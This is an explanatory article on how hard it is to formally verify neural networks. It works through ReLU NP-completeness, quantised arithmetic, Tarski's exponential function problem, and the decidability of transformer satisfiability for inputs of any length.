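# Can large neural networks be formally verified, given how hard the problem is in the worst case?

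## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives good answers on examples, but nobody specifies what it should do on every other input. Formal verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. The methods come from verifying ordinary software, and much of the interest in them comes from uses such as driving and medical diagnosis, where one wrong output can do harm.

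Theorists have shown that the general problem of verifying transformers, the architecture behind large language models, is extremely hard and in some versions impossible. Engineers have nonetheless proved properties of real networks. These results are compatible because the two groups pose the question differently.

### The claim and its negation

Proving something about a neural network f means showing that a condition P(f(x)) on its output holds for every x in a set X of allowed inputs. X and P together make up the specification. The condition may also depend on the input. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) writes it as a function of x and f(x) that must never be negative, and notes that one can usually treat this function as part of the network.

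The claim fails exactly when some x in X makes P(f(x)) false. Such an x is a counterexample. Many tools therefore check whether "x in X and not P(f(x))" is satisfiable, meaning that at least one x makes it true. A query in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) consists of a network, an input property and an undesired output property. The answer SAT comes with a counterexample, while UNSAT means the claim holds.

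The property P has to be stated exactly, which rules out much of what people would like to prove. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is very hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that if we could, we would probably not need the network. The properties people can write down are narrower. For example, a small change to an image should not change its label, a loan decision should not depend on gender, and a small network should assign inputs to the same classes as the large one it replaces.

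### A network small enough to prove by hand

A feed-forward layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation in this field is ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without activation functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear function.

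Bollig gives an example with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)
output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

On the input (3, 2) this network returns 3.049, and on (4, 9) it returns 9.026, so one might guess that it returns roughly the larger input. Suppose the specification is that whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the output is within 0.1 of the larger one. Both tests pass, but the network violates the specification on (10, 0), where it returns 10.853. The inputs that violate it form a thin wedge covering about 3.8% of the input square, and a tester who draws twenty points at random will miss the wedge 46% of the time.

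If we shrink X to the inputs with x₁ ≤ x₂, the third unit receives a number that is zero or negative, so h₃ = 0. The other two units never receive negative numbers, so their ReLUs change nothing. The output is therefore the linear function 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂, which differs from x₂ by at most 0.07 anywhere in the region. This calculation proves the bound for infinitely many inputs at once.

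It was easy because the region determined which ReLUs were on and which were off. When k of them are undetermined, a proof by cases may need up to 2^k cases. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, sort the methods for certifying networks into adversarial attack and defence, testing, and formal verification, and observe that only verification can guarantee the absence of errors. To give that guarantee, a verifier must work through the cases or find some way around them.

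### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation. The 2022 survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* describes soundness as preventing missed violations and completeness as preventing false alarms.

Many verifiers give up completeness for speed, so they have a third possible answer, "unknown". The small network above shows how this happens. If x₁ ranges from 4 to 5 and x₂ from 8 to 9, the largest output is about 9.026, so the claim that the output never exceeds 9.05 is true. Interval arithmetic, the simplest sound method, bounds each unit separately and then combines the bounds. This gives an upper bound of 9.105, because it uses x₁ = 5 to maximize h₁ and x₁ = 4 to maximize h₂, although x₁ can't be both at once. The bound is valid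 but too loose to decide whether the claim is true. According to *Vehicle* (2022), incomplete verifiers perform better than sound and complete ones such as Marabou, but when they fail to prove a claim, they don't show whether a counterexample exists.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. The usefulness of a sound but incomplete verifier therefore depends on the share of true properties it can prove. Completeness also depends on the logical language used to state the problem. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a failed proof yields a real counterexample if the logical formula can express every function in the network exactly. Linear arithmetic can express ReLU exactly, but not the exponentials inside a transformer.

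Even a verifier with a sound design may have bugs that make it unsound in practice, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns. A single input that violates a property the verifier has "proved" is enough to show that it is unsound.

### Regions of numbers and sets of texts

The specification researchers have studied most is local robustness. It requires a classifier to give the same answer for every input within a fixed distance of a given input. For an image classifier, X is then a small region around one image. This region can still contain a huge number of images. In a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, letting each pixel change by at most one brightness level gives up to 3^784 images, a number with 375 digits. But the region has a fixed number of dimensions and a simple shape, so a verifier can reason about it as a whole, as in the proof above. The main weakness of local robustness is that each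 proof covers only the region around one image, so a proof for one picture of a stop sign does not carry over to another picture.

A specification can also cover texts of any length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, give the example of a transformer that should accept a text only if every key in it is immediately followed by a value. In the negated form, the question is whether the transformer accepts any text in which some key is not immediately followed by a value. Here X has unbounded dimension and is not defined by closeness to a centre point.

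The simplest question of this kind is whether the transformer accepts any text at all, which is called satisfiability or non-emptiness. Any verifier able to handle richer specifications could also answer this question, by checking the specification "accepts nothing". So if satisfiability is hard, every verification task that includes it is hard too.

### What a transformer computes

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model looks up a vector for each token and usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each transformer layer then updates the vector at every position in two steps.

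The first step is attention. The layer multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position in view by two other matrices to get a key and a value. The product of the query with each key is a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result is the weighted average of the values. A layer usually does several of these computations, called attention heads, side by side. In models that write text, each position has only itself and earlier positions in view.

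In the second step, a small feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately. Neither step fixes the number of tokens, so the same weights can handle a text of any length.

Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions. With scores of 3, 7, 4 and 7, one version gives all the weight to the first 7 and another splits it equally between the two 7s. Theorists also treat the transformer as something that accepts or rejects a text. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) compute one number from the vector at the last position and count the text as accepted if the number is positive. For a language model, that number could be the score of one possible next token minus the score of another.

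### How theorists measure difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the computing resources needed to solve them grow with the size n of the instance. The problems here all have yes-or-no answers.

| Class | What membership means |
|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers in polynomial time, for example n³ steps |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short certificate that one can check in polynomial time |
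| coNP | Every "no" has such a certificate |
| EXP | An algorithm answers in exponential time, 2 to the power of a polynomial in n |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that one can check in exponential time |
| EXPSPACE | An algorithm answers using exponential memory |
| 3EXP | An algorithm answers in triply exponential time, a tower of three exponentials over a polynomial in n |

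Starting from EXP and moving down, each class contains all the classes above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every problem in it.

If a property of a neural network is false, a counterexample proves it false, and anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so deciding whether the property holds is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, which few theorists believe, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof.

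EXPSPACE limits a machine's memory, which indirectly limits its running time. A machine with m bits of memory has about 2^m possible states, and once it repeats a state it is in a loop. Exponential memory therefore allows doubly exponential running time, and theorists believe that the hardest problems in the class need that much time.

Undecidable problems lie beyond all these classes, because no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, however long it runs. Satisfiability for some idealised transformers is undecidable, and *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) shows that two attention layers are enough for this. Trying all texts in order of length will eventually find an accepted one if one exists, but no algorithm can confirm in every case that there is none.

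Repeated exponentials quickly become hard to picture. For an instance of size 4, one exponential gives 2^4 = 16, two give 2^16 = 65,536, and three give 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. A computer running a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed a 36-digit number of steps. At size 5, the three values are 32, about 4.3 billion, and a number with about 1.3 billion digits.

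Such figures can be upper bounds or lower bounds. An upper bound is a proof that some algorithm solves every instance within the stated amount of computation. It may be very pessimistic. Bollig lists doubly and triply exponential upper bounds for procedures that decide statements of arithmetic, but thinks the procedures may still run well in practice. A lower bound, or hardness result, is a proof that some instances require at least the stated amount of computation from every algorithm, often under a standard assumption such as P being different from NP. Proving a lower bound requires only a family of hard instances, which may look nothing like a trained network.

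What n counts also matters. Bergsträßer and colleagues count the bits in the shortest binary description of the transformer and set no limit on the length of the text. For a model with eight billion 16-bit weights, n can be as large as 128 billion, and even n³ steps would be too many to run. Other results count the length of the input, or the description and input together.

The way an input is written can change a problem's complexity class without changing the task. Sälzer and colleagues ask whether a transformer accepts some text of at most n tokens. This problem is NP-complete if n is written in unary, as a row of n strokes, and NEXP-complete if n is written in binary, although the search through the texts is the same. A limit of one million takes a million strokes but only 20 binary digits, so a text of a million tokens is about as long as the unary instance but exponentially longer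 than the binary one.

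## How hard is the problem when the input has a fixed size?

An image classifier takes the same number of pixels every time, and a transformer that always receives 512 tokens also has a fixed number of inputs. How hard such a network is to verify depends mainly on the arithmetic inside it. If the network uses only ReLUs and linear steps, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. If it uses exponentials and the answer has to be exact, nobody knows whether any algorithm solves the problem in every case.

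### Short certificates for ReLU networks

A linear specification uses linear inequalities to define both the allowed inputs and the outputs to rule out. A list of which ReLUs are on and which are off reduces the network to a linear function, as in the earlier proof by hand. Searching for a counterexample then means solving a linear program, which is a system of linear inequalities. A few extra inequalities ensure that the solution switches the ReLUs as listed. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so when a counterexample exists, its list of ReLU states is a short certificate of that fact, with one bit per ReLU.

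This proof comes from Sälzer and Lange. Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, had used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but they gave no limit on its length. Their argument therefore did not rule out that every counterexample might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange also supplied the missing limit. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial length, so a network that has a counterexample also has one of polynomial length.

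The same proof gives an algorithm that tries every list of active ReLUs and solves a linear program for each. With a hundred ReLUs, that is up to about 10^30 linear programs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

### A logic puzzle inside one hidden layer

To show that no algorithm does fundamentally better (unless P equals NP), theorists translate a known hard problem into verification. The usual choice is 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange show that a network with a single hidden layer and a single output can encode any such instance. One of their example formulas is:

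(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its output is a sum of two kinds of terms:

- For each variable, the network adds ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½). This is the distance of x from ½, and it reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1.
- For each clause, the network subtracts ReLU(1 − s), where s adds up the clause's three inputs and counts a negated variable as 1 − x. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the subtracted term is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.

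With four variables, the output never exceeds 2, and it equals 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The input (1, 1, 1, 0) makes all three clauses true and gives 2. The input (0, 1, 0, 0) makes the third clause false and gives 1. The fractional input (0.5, 1, 1, 0) gives 1.5. The property "the output is always below 2" is therefore false exactly when the formula has a solution. This network has 11 hidden ReLUs, and a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m. A fast verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

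Forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1 is the part that is easy to get wrong. Katz and colleagues used the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) with a small ε and claimed that it lies between 0 and ε only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. But with ε = 0.1, the input 0.2 gives exactly 0, so 0.2 wrongly counts as a truth value. Their conclusion was right, but the proof needed a different expression.

### Simpler networks are no easier

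Real networks are unlikely to avoid this hardness by having a simpler structure than the encoding. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard when all weights and constants come from just three numbers, one negative, one zero and one positive. It also remains NP-hard when every unit has at most two non-zero inputs.

Narrow layers do not make the problem easy either. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that it is NP-complete even with layers of four ReLU units, if the network may be deep. The construction encodes a list of truth values as the digits of one number. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same method in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. A number that starts with 1 is at most ½ and one that starts with 3 is at least ¾, and this gap lets a continuous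 function extract the first digit. Successive layers can then extract the digits one by one.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain the digit 0 or 2 and encode nothing. A verifier has to cover those inputs too, because practical specifications allow every point in a solid box. Bournez and colleagues therefore use the fourth unit as a flag, whose value rises above zero as soon as the network reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero.

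The problem can thus be hard for a wide network with one hidden layer or for a deep network with narrow layers. Limiting both width and depth makes the problem easy, but only because it limits the number of ReLUs.

Using a network repeatedly also makes verification harder. A neural controller, for example, acts on a system in steps, each starting from the result of the last. Bournez and colleagues consider a network of width four that receives its own output as its next input, and ask whether it can reach a forbidden region within T steps. This problem is NP-complete if T is written in unary and NEXP-complete if T is written in binary. It is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited, even though the state has at most four numbers.

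### Rounded numbers

The results so far mostly assume exact fractions. Hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after each operation, and engineers often use even fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantisation. The problem remains NP-hard even though there are then only finitely many possible inputs, because the 3-SAT encoding uses only simple weights such as ½ and 1, which any reasonable number format stores exactly.

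Fixing the input size makes it easier to prove that the problem is in NP, because a counterexample is then a list of numbers of known length that one can check by running the network. This argument applies not only to ReLU networks but to any network that a computer can run in polynomial time, including one that computes softmax in rounded arithmetic.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) study two complications for ReLU networks in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. The first is bit-vector specifications, which can refer to individual bits and so can describe sets that linear inequalities cannot, such as "all even numbers". The second is that the number format may be separate from the network, as when a developer delivers exact weights and recommends running them at a certain bit width. Writing the width "64" takes only two decimal digits, so the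 width can be exponential in the length of the problem's description.

Their results involve one more class. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, and it lies between NP and EXP.

| Arithmetic | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | – |
| Network already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
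| Separate floating-point format, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate floating-point format, any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

Henzinger and colleagues proved the PSPACE-hardness in 2021, and some later papers took it to mean that quantisation itself makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the hardness to the richer specifications instead. But their own results show that verification with bit-vector specifications is still NP-complete when the network is already quantised. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard only when a bit-vector specification is combined with a separate format whose width may be enormous. For a network already converted to 8 or 16 bits, the second row applies.

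The PSPACE algorithm avoids storing such wide numbers. It reads all of them in parallel, one bit at a time from the least significant end, and stores only its position, the carries and which ReLUs are on. This works for fixed-point numbers because each bit of a sum depends only on the bits at that position and the carry. To add two floating-point numbers with different exponents, a computer must first shift one to align it with the other. The shift can span more bits than polynomial memory can hold, so the last row has a gap between its lower and upper bounds.

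The proof that linear specifications with a separate format are NP-complete is brief. It bounds the length of a counterexample using a theorem about exact linear programs, which involve no rounding, so this result is less certain than the one for networks that are already quantised.

### Exponentials and Tarski's problem

Sigmoid, the function e^x / (e^x + 1), and tanh, a stretched and shifted sigmoid, are smooth activation functions. Softmax also uses exponentials, but many classifiers apply it only at the end, to turn scores into probabilities. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) points out that softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so a verifier that only checks which class scores highest can leave out this final softmax.

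A claim about the probabilities themselves is harder to simplify. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) removes the softmax fraction by multiplying both sides by its denominator, which leaves a weighted sum of exponentials. With three classes and scores y₁, y₂ and y₃, for example, "the first class has a probability of at least 0.9" becomes 0.1e^y₁ ≥ 0.9(e^y₂ + e^y₃). Transformers also use softmax in every attention layer, and later layers depend on the weights it produces, so the verifier can't drop it there.

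Even without exponentials, curved functions make exact verification harder. If a ReLU network has a counterexample, it has one whose coordinates are all fractions, but a system that can multiply may require x² = 2, whose solutions can't be written as fractions. Deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution is the standard problem for the complexity class ∃R, which contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. According to the compendium *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), verification is ∃R-hard for many common non-linear activation functions.

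Problems in ∃R are at least decidable. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". He then asked whether an algorithm could still do this if the statements may also use the function e^x. This question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, has been open since the 1950s.

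*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that exact verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. NLReLU is the function ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

In one direction, the verification question is translated into a formula by replacing each y = sigmoid(x) in the network with the equation (e^x + 1)·y = e^x. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would then decide whether the formula is true. Softmax can be translated the same way. If an attention head has scores s₁ to sₙ, each weight wᵢ satisfies wᵢ·(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ) = e^sᵢ. With a fixed number of tokens, there are finitely many such equations.

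The other direction has to build logarithms and multiplication out of activation functions. A logical formula can use an activation function backwards: the condition sigmoid(a) = x forces a to be ln(x) − ln(1 − x). For x between 0 and 1, Isac and colleagues combine three functions so that everything except ln(x) cancels:

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x)

Multiplication of positive numbers follows because ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b). The construction needs NLReLU, which few networks use, and Isac and colleagues hope to remove this requirement. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, they prove that verification is decidable if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. They do not prove the converse, so verification of these networks might be decidable even if the answer is negative. They also cite an earlier proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one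 hidden layer.

Training leads to the same open problem. In *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) ask whether some choice of weights brings a network's error below a given threshold. This question is decidable for sigmoid networks if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer, and it is undecidable for networks with sine activations.

### Telling zero from almost zero

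The best partial answer to Tarski's question is Macintyre and Wilkie's 1996 theorem that real arithmetic with e^x is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is that if none of n complex numbers is a combination of the others with rational coefficients, then among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n are not linked by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Most specialists expect the conjecture to be true, but a proof seems far away. The conjecture would imply that e + π is irrational, which nobody has proved.

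The algorithm must recognise when an expression equals zero. For example, 1001e − 2721 is about 0.00011, so a calculator that shows three decimal places displays it as zero. Computing more digits shows that it is not zero. If an expression is zero, however, computing more digits never proves it, because a non-zero digit might still come later. The algorithm therefore needs a bound, computed in advance, on how close to zero a non-zero value can be. Schanuel's conjecture implies that a procedure can compute such a bound for the expressions that arise.

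For a network, the trouble arises only in a narrow set of cases. Suppose the claim is that the output never exceeds c on a solid box of inputs. If some output does exceed c, then so do the outputs for a small region of inputs around it. That region contains inputs whose coordinates are all fractions, and a systematic search through such inputs will find one. Hankala and colleagues prove a general version of this for formulas that contain only strict inequalities. If every output instead stays below c by some margin, cutting the box into smaller and smaller pieces and bounding the output on each will eventually prove the claim. Neither procedure stops if the largest output is exactly c.

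### Allowing a small error

Bournez and colleagues define a version of the problem that removes these borderline cases by allowing a small tolerance δ. Suppose outputs of 1 or more are forbidden and δ is 0.01. The algorithm must answer "yes, reachable" if some output is at least 0.99, and "no" if every output is below 0.98. If the largest output lies in between, either answer is acceptable.

A "no" still proves the original claim, since it rules out every output of 0.99 or more, but a "yes" may be a false alarm, because the largest output could be 0.985. A verifier built on this version is therefore sound but not complete.

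With this change, a problem that may have no algorithm becomes NP-complete. Bournez and colleagues prove this for layers of six units and many activation functions, including sigmoid, tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers. The functions must be computable in polynomial time and have a computable limit on their steepness over any bounded interval. Short certificates exist because of the steepness limit. Since a tiny change in the input can cause only a small change in the output, one can round a counterexample to polynomially many digits and stay within the tolerance. The theorem concerns activation functions of one variable, so it does not formally cover softmax attention, although attention also has limited steepness when its inputs are bounded.

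Isac and colleagues show that the tolerant version can handle any specification made of linear conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". They add a few units to the network for each part of the specification, so that the final output is at least 0 exactly when the specification holds. For example, −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) expresses "and" because it is at least 0 exactly when a and b are both at least 0. The tolerance applies only to the final output, and all earlier computations remain exact.

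### Where the triply exponential bound comes from

Another way to avoid Schanuel's conjecture is to keep the exactness that tolerance gives up, but use only part of the exponential function. In *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*, Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti (2026) consider systems of polynomial equations and inequalities that may also require some of the unknowns to be integer powers of a fixed base. With base e, an example is the question of whether any integer power of e lies between 1,000 and 1,100. One does, since e⁷ is about 1,096.6.

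The cost of deciding whether such a system has a solution depends on the base:

| Base | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| A natural number, such as 2 | NEXP |
| An algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients), such as √2 | EXPSPACE |
| e, π and several related families of numbers | 3EXP |

The algorithm first rewrites the problem, in exponential time, so that every unknown is an integer power of the base. It then searches a finite range of powers that is proven to contain a solution if one exists.

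Both the range and the checking depend on what Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti call a root barrier. A root barrier for the base ξ guarantees that, for every polynomial p with integer coefficients, p(ξ) is either zero or at least e^(−σ) in absolute value, where σ depends only on the polynomial's degree d and its largest coefficient h. The algorithm can then tell whether p(ξ) is zero by computing digits until its error is less than half of e^(−σ).

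The strength of the barrier determines the running time. The theorem covers barriers of the form σ = c·(d + ln h)^k, with the logarithm rounded up. If k = 1, the algorithm runs in doubly exponential time. Algebraic bases have a barrier with k = 1, and a further trick improves their bound to EXPSPACE. For e, the proof uses a barrier with k greater than 1, which allows non-zero values much closer to zero, so the running time becomes triply exponential.

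All three entries in the table are upper bounds, not hardness results, and a better root barrier or a different algorithm might lower the figure for base e. Older results were much worse. For powers of 2, Avigad and Yin's 2007 procedure takes non-elementary time even to eliminate a single unknown, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time. Their procedure also handles statements that mix "for all" and "there exists", while the new bounds apply only to "there exists" statements, which are all that a search for counterexamples needs.

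The 3EXP result does not cover softmax networks, because softmax uses the function e^x, which the language of integer powers lacks. A formula can express that w is some integer power of e, but it has no general way to express that w is e raised to the score the network has computed. Adding e^x to the language would make it undecidable. The integers would then be exactly the numbers x for which e^x is an integer power of e, so formulas could express any polynomial equation with integer unknowns, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution.

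The result can still help with problems that use exponentials in a limited way. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti apply their method to a problem about risk in games of chance and show that the problem is decidable in exponential time, without assuming Schanuel's conjecture as an earlier proof did. Nobody appears to have published a similar reduction for neural networks, or a triply exponential bound for softmax networks. If Schanuel's conjecture holds, Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem implies that exact verification of a softmax transformer on fixed-length inputs is decidable, but it gives no bound on the running time.

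## How hard is it when a transformer may read text of any length?

When a network has a fixed number of inputs, a counterexample is a list of numbers of known length. But a transformer can read text of any length, and many useful specifications cover every length, such as the rule that a value must follow every key. A verifier that tries texts one by one can therefore never finish checking them all. Depending on the transformer's design, satisfiability ranges from being in NEXP to being undecidable.

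Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, call unlimited input length a useful abstraction, but add that real models have a fixed context window, for example 256,000 tokens.

### Results by type of transformer

When several positions tie for the highest score, unique hard attention picks either the earliest or the latest, while average hard attention splits the weight among them. A future mask hides later positions, and a strict future mask also hides the current one. With logarithmic precision, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so doubling the length adds a constant number of bits.

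Most of the results below come from work already introduced. The two on masked softmax attention come from *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026).

| Attention | Precision | Information about position | Satisfiability | Bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hard | Exact or logarithmic | Position number and a running sum | Undecidable | Lower | Sälzer and colleagues |
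| Uniform averaging, a special case of softmax | Exact or logarithmic | None | Undecidable | Lower | *The Counting Power of Transformers* |
| Softmax | Fixed outside attention, logarithmic inside | Future mask | Undecidable | Lower | Yang and colleagues |
| Softmax or average hard | Fixed | Periodic encoding, no mask | In NEXP | Upper | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Average hard | Fixed | Any encoding, no mask | Decidable, NEXP-hard | Lower | Sälzer and colleagues |
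| Unique hard | Exact or fixed | Masks only | EXPSPACE-complete | Both | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Unique hard, ties go to the earliest position | Exact or fixed | Strict future mask | In NEXP | Upper | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Softmax | Fixed everywhere | Strict future mask | In NEXP (inferred) | Upper | Yang and colleagues |

In every undecidable case, the precision inside attention can grow with the text. The problem is always decidable when precision is fixed throughout the transformer. It is also decidable for unique hard attention, even with exact fractions, because this kind of attention copies one vector instead of averaging many, so its numbers don't need more precision as the text gets longer.

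### A text that records a computation

Theorists prove satisfiability undecidable by building transformers that accept a text only if it records a successful computation. Sälzer and colleagues use tilings for this. A tiling problem has a finite set of tile types, rules about which tiles may be adjacent in a row or column, a starting tile and a final tile. In their version, the tiles form a triangle, with one tile in row 0, two in row 1 and so on. The question is whether some finite triangle obeys the rules and ends with the final tile.

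No algorithm can answer this question for every set of tiles. One row of tiles can represent a computer's memory at one moment and the next row its memory one step later, so the question amounts to asking whether a program ever finishes.

The transformer receives the triangle as text, row by row, and has to compare each tile with its neighbours. If rows are numbered from 0, the neighbour in the next row comes i + 1 places after a tile in row i. For example, the second tile of row 2 is fifth in the text, and its neighbour in row 3 is eighth.

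Four layers are enough to check a triangle of tiles. The positional encoding supplies each position's number i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i, from which the first two layers compute every tile's row and column. In the third layer, three attention heads retrieve the previous tile, the next tile and the tile in the same column of the next row, and a small feed-forward network checks the rules. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position. This transformer accepts at least one text exactly when a valid triangle exists, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also solve the tiling problem.

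The numbers in this computation grow only polynomially with the length of the text, so logarithmic precision is enough to store them exactly and the problem remains undecidable. But the heads must use hard attention to pick out exact positions, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for softmax.

### Polynomial equations without positions or masks

*The Counting Power of Transformers* settles the softmax case with a much simpler transformer. It has no positional encoding and no mask, so it can use only the number of tokens of each kind, not their order. It can still express polynomial equations with whole-number unknowns. Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, answered Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such an equation has a solution.

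A possible solution to the equation x² − 2y² = 1 can be written as a text with x copies of the letter a followed by y copies of the letter b. For example, "aaabb" represents x = 3 and y = 2, and an end marker brings the text to six tokens.

If all attention scores are equal, attention averages over the whole text, so the first layer can compute the share of a's, which is 3/6. To square this number, each position with an a keeps the value 3/6, and every other position sets it to 0. The next layer averages again and gets 3 × (3/6) / 6 = 9/36, which is x²/36. The same steps give 4/36 for the b's and 1/36 for the end marker, which stands for the constant 1. The equation becomes 9/36 − 2 × 4/36 − 1/36 = 0, so the attempt succeeds.

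A single ReLU can set a value to zero at some positions. If v is between 0 and 1, and u is 1 at each a and 0 elsewhere, then ReLU(v − (1 − u)) is v at each a and 0 elsewhere. To test the equation, the network can subtract the absolute value of the total from 1/36. Any non-zero total has an absolute value of at least 1/36, so the result is positive only if the equation holds.

Higher powers would need more layers, but adding unknowns avoids them. For example, x³ = 5y becomes the pair of equations u = x² and ux = 5y. Two attention layers are therefore enough for undecidability, but one is not. Softmax with equal scores is plain averaging, so the result applies directly to softmax transformers. It depends on precision, because each token's share in a text of length n is 1/n, which arithmetic with a fixed number of bits rounds to zero once n is large enough.

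Yang and colleagues also start from Hilbert's tenth problem and prove undecidability for two-layer softmax transformers that use fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. Their proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting and comparison.

All these transformers read a text and answer immediately. Many current language models first write intermediate tokens and read them back, which is called chain of thought. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete*, prove that softmax transformers with unlimited chain of thought can perform any computation a computer can. For texts in general, their construction needs relative positional encodings, which let attention depend on the relative position of two tokens. Without these encodings, the programs behind the construction cannot even recognise palindromes. For models this powerful,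 even whether a model accepts one given text is undecidable, because no algorithm can always determine whether the model will ever stop writing.

### Limiting the length or the precision

The simplest way to make satisfiability decidable is to limit the length of the text. The problem is then NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. Sälzer and colleagues prove the upper bounds for every transformer that a computer can run in polynomial time. Their proof guesses a text and runs the transformer on it. The lower bounds hold for transformers powerful enough to check the triangles, because the same construction works for triangles of limited size.

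A length limit does not make an exhaustive search practical. With 100,000 possible tokens, the number of texts that exactly fill a window of 256,000 tokens has more than 1.28 million digits.

With fixed precision, the problem can be decidable even without a limit on text length. Sälzer and colleagues consider fixed-precision transformers that have no mask and whose positional encoding repeats after p positions. If such a transformer accepts some text, it accepts one of at most exponential length. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess that text and check it in exponential time, so the problem is in NEXP.

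This is because one can cut pieces out of a longer text without changing the answer. Without a mask, two positions with the same token and the same place in the repeating encoding always have the same vector, so the number of different vectors in a layer is at most the number of token types times p. Suppose the computer adds up the attention terms from left to right. Each running total has a fixed number of bits, so in a long enough text the totals must all at once return to the values they had at an earlier position with the same place in the encoding. Removing the text between those two positions leaves the final totals unchanged, so the transformer still accepts.

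A matching lower bound is harder to prove. To encode a tiling of exponential size, the transformer must reject texts that are too long. With a repeating encoding, it can detect them only if the period p is as long as the tiling. Since p counts towards the transformer's size, the transformer would have to be exponentially large. Sälzer and colleagues therefore prove NEXP-hardness only for arbitrary positional encodings, which can number about 2^b positions with b bits. For those encodings, they show that the problem is decidable but give no upper bound on its complexity, so the upper and lower bounds apply to different models.

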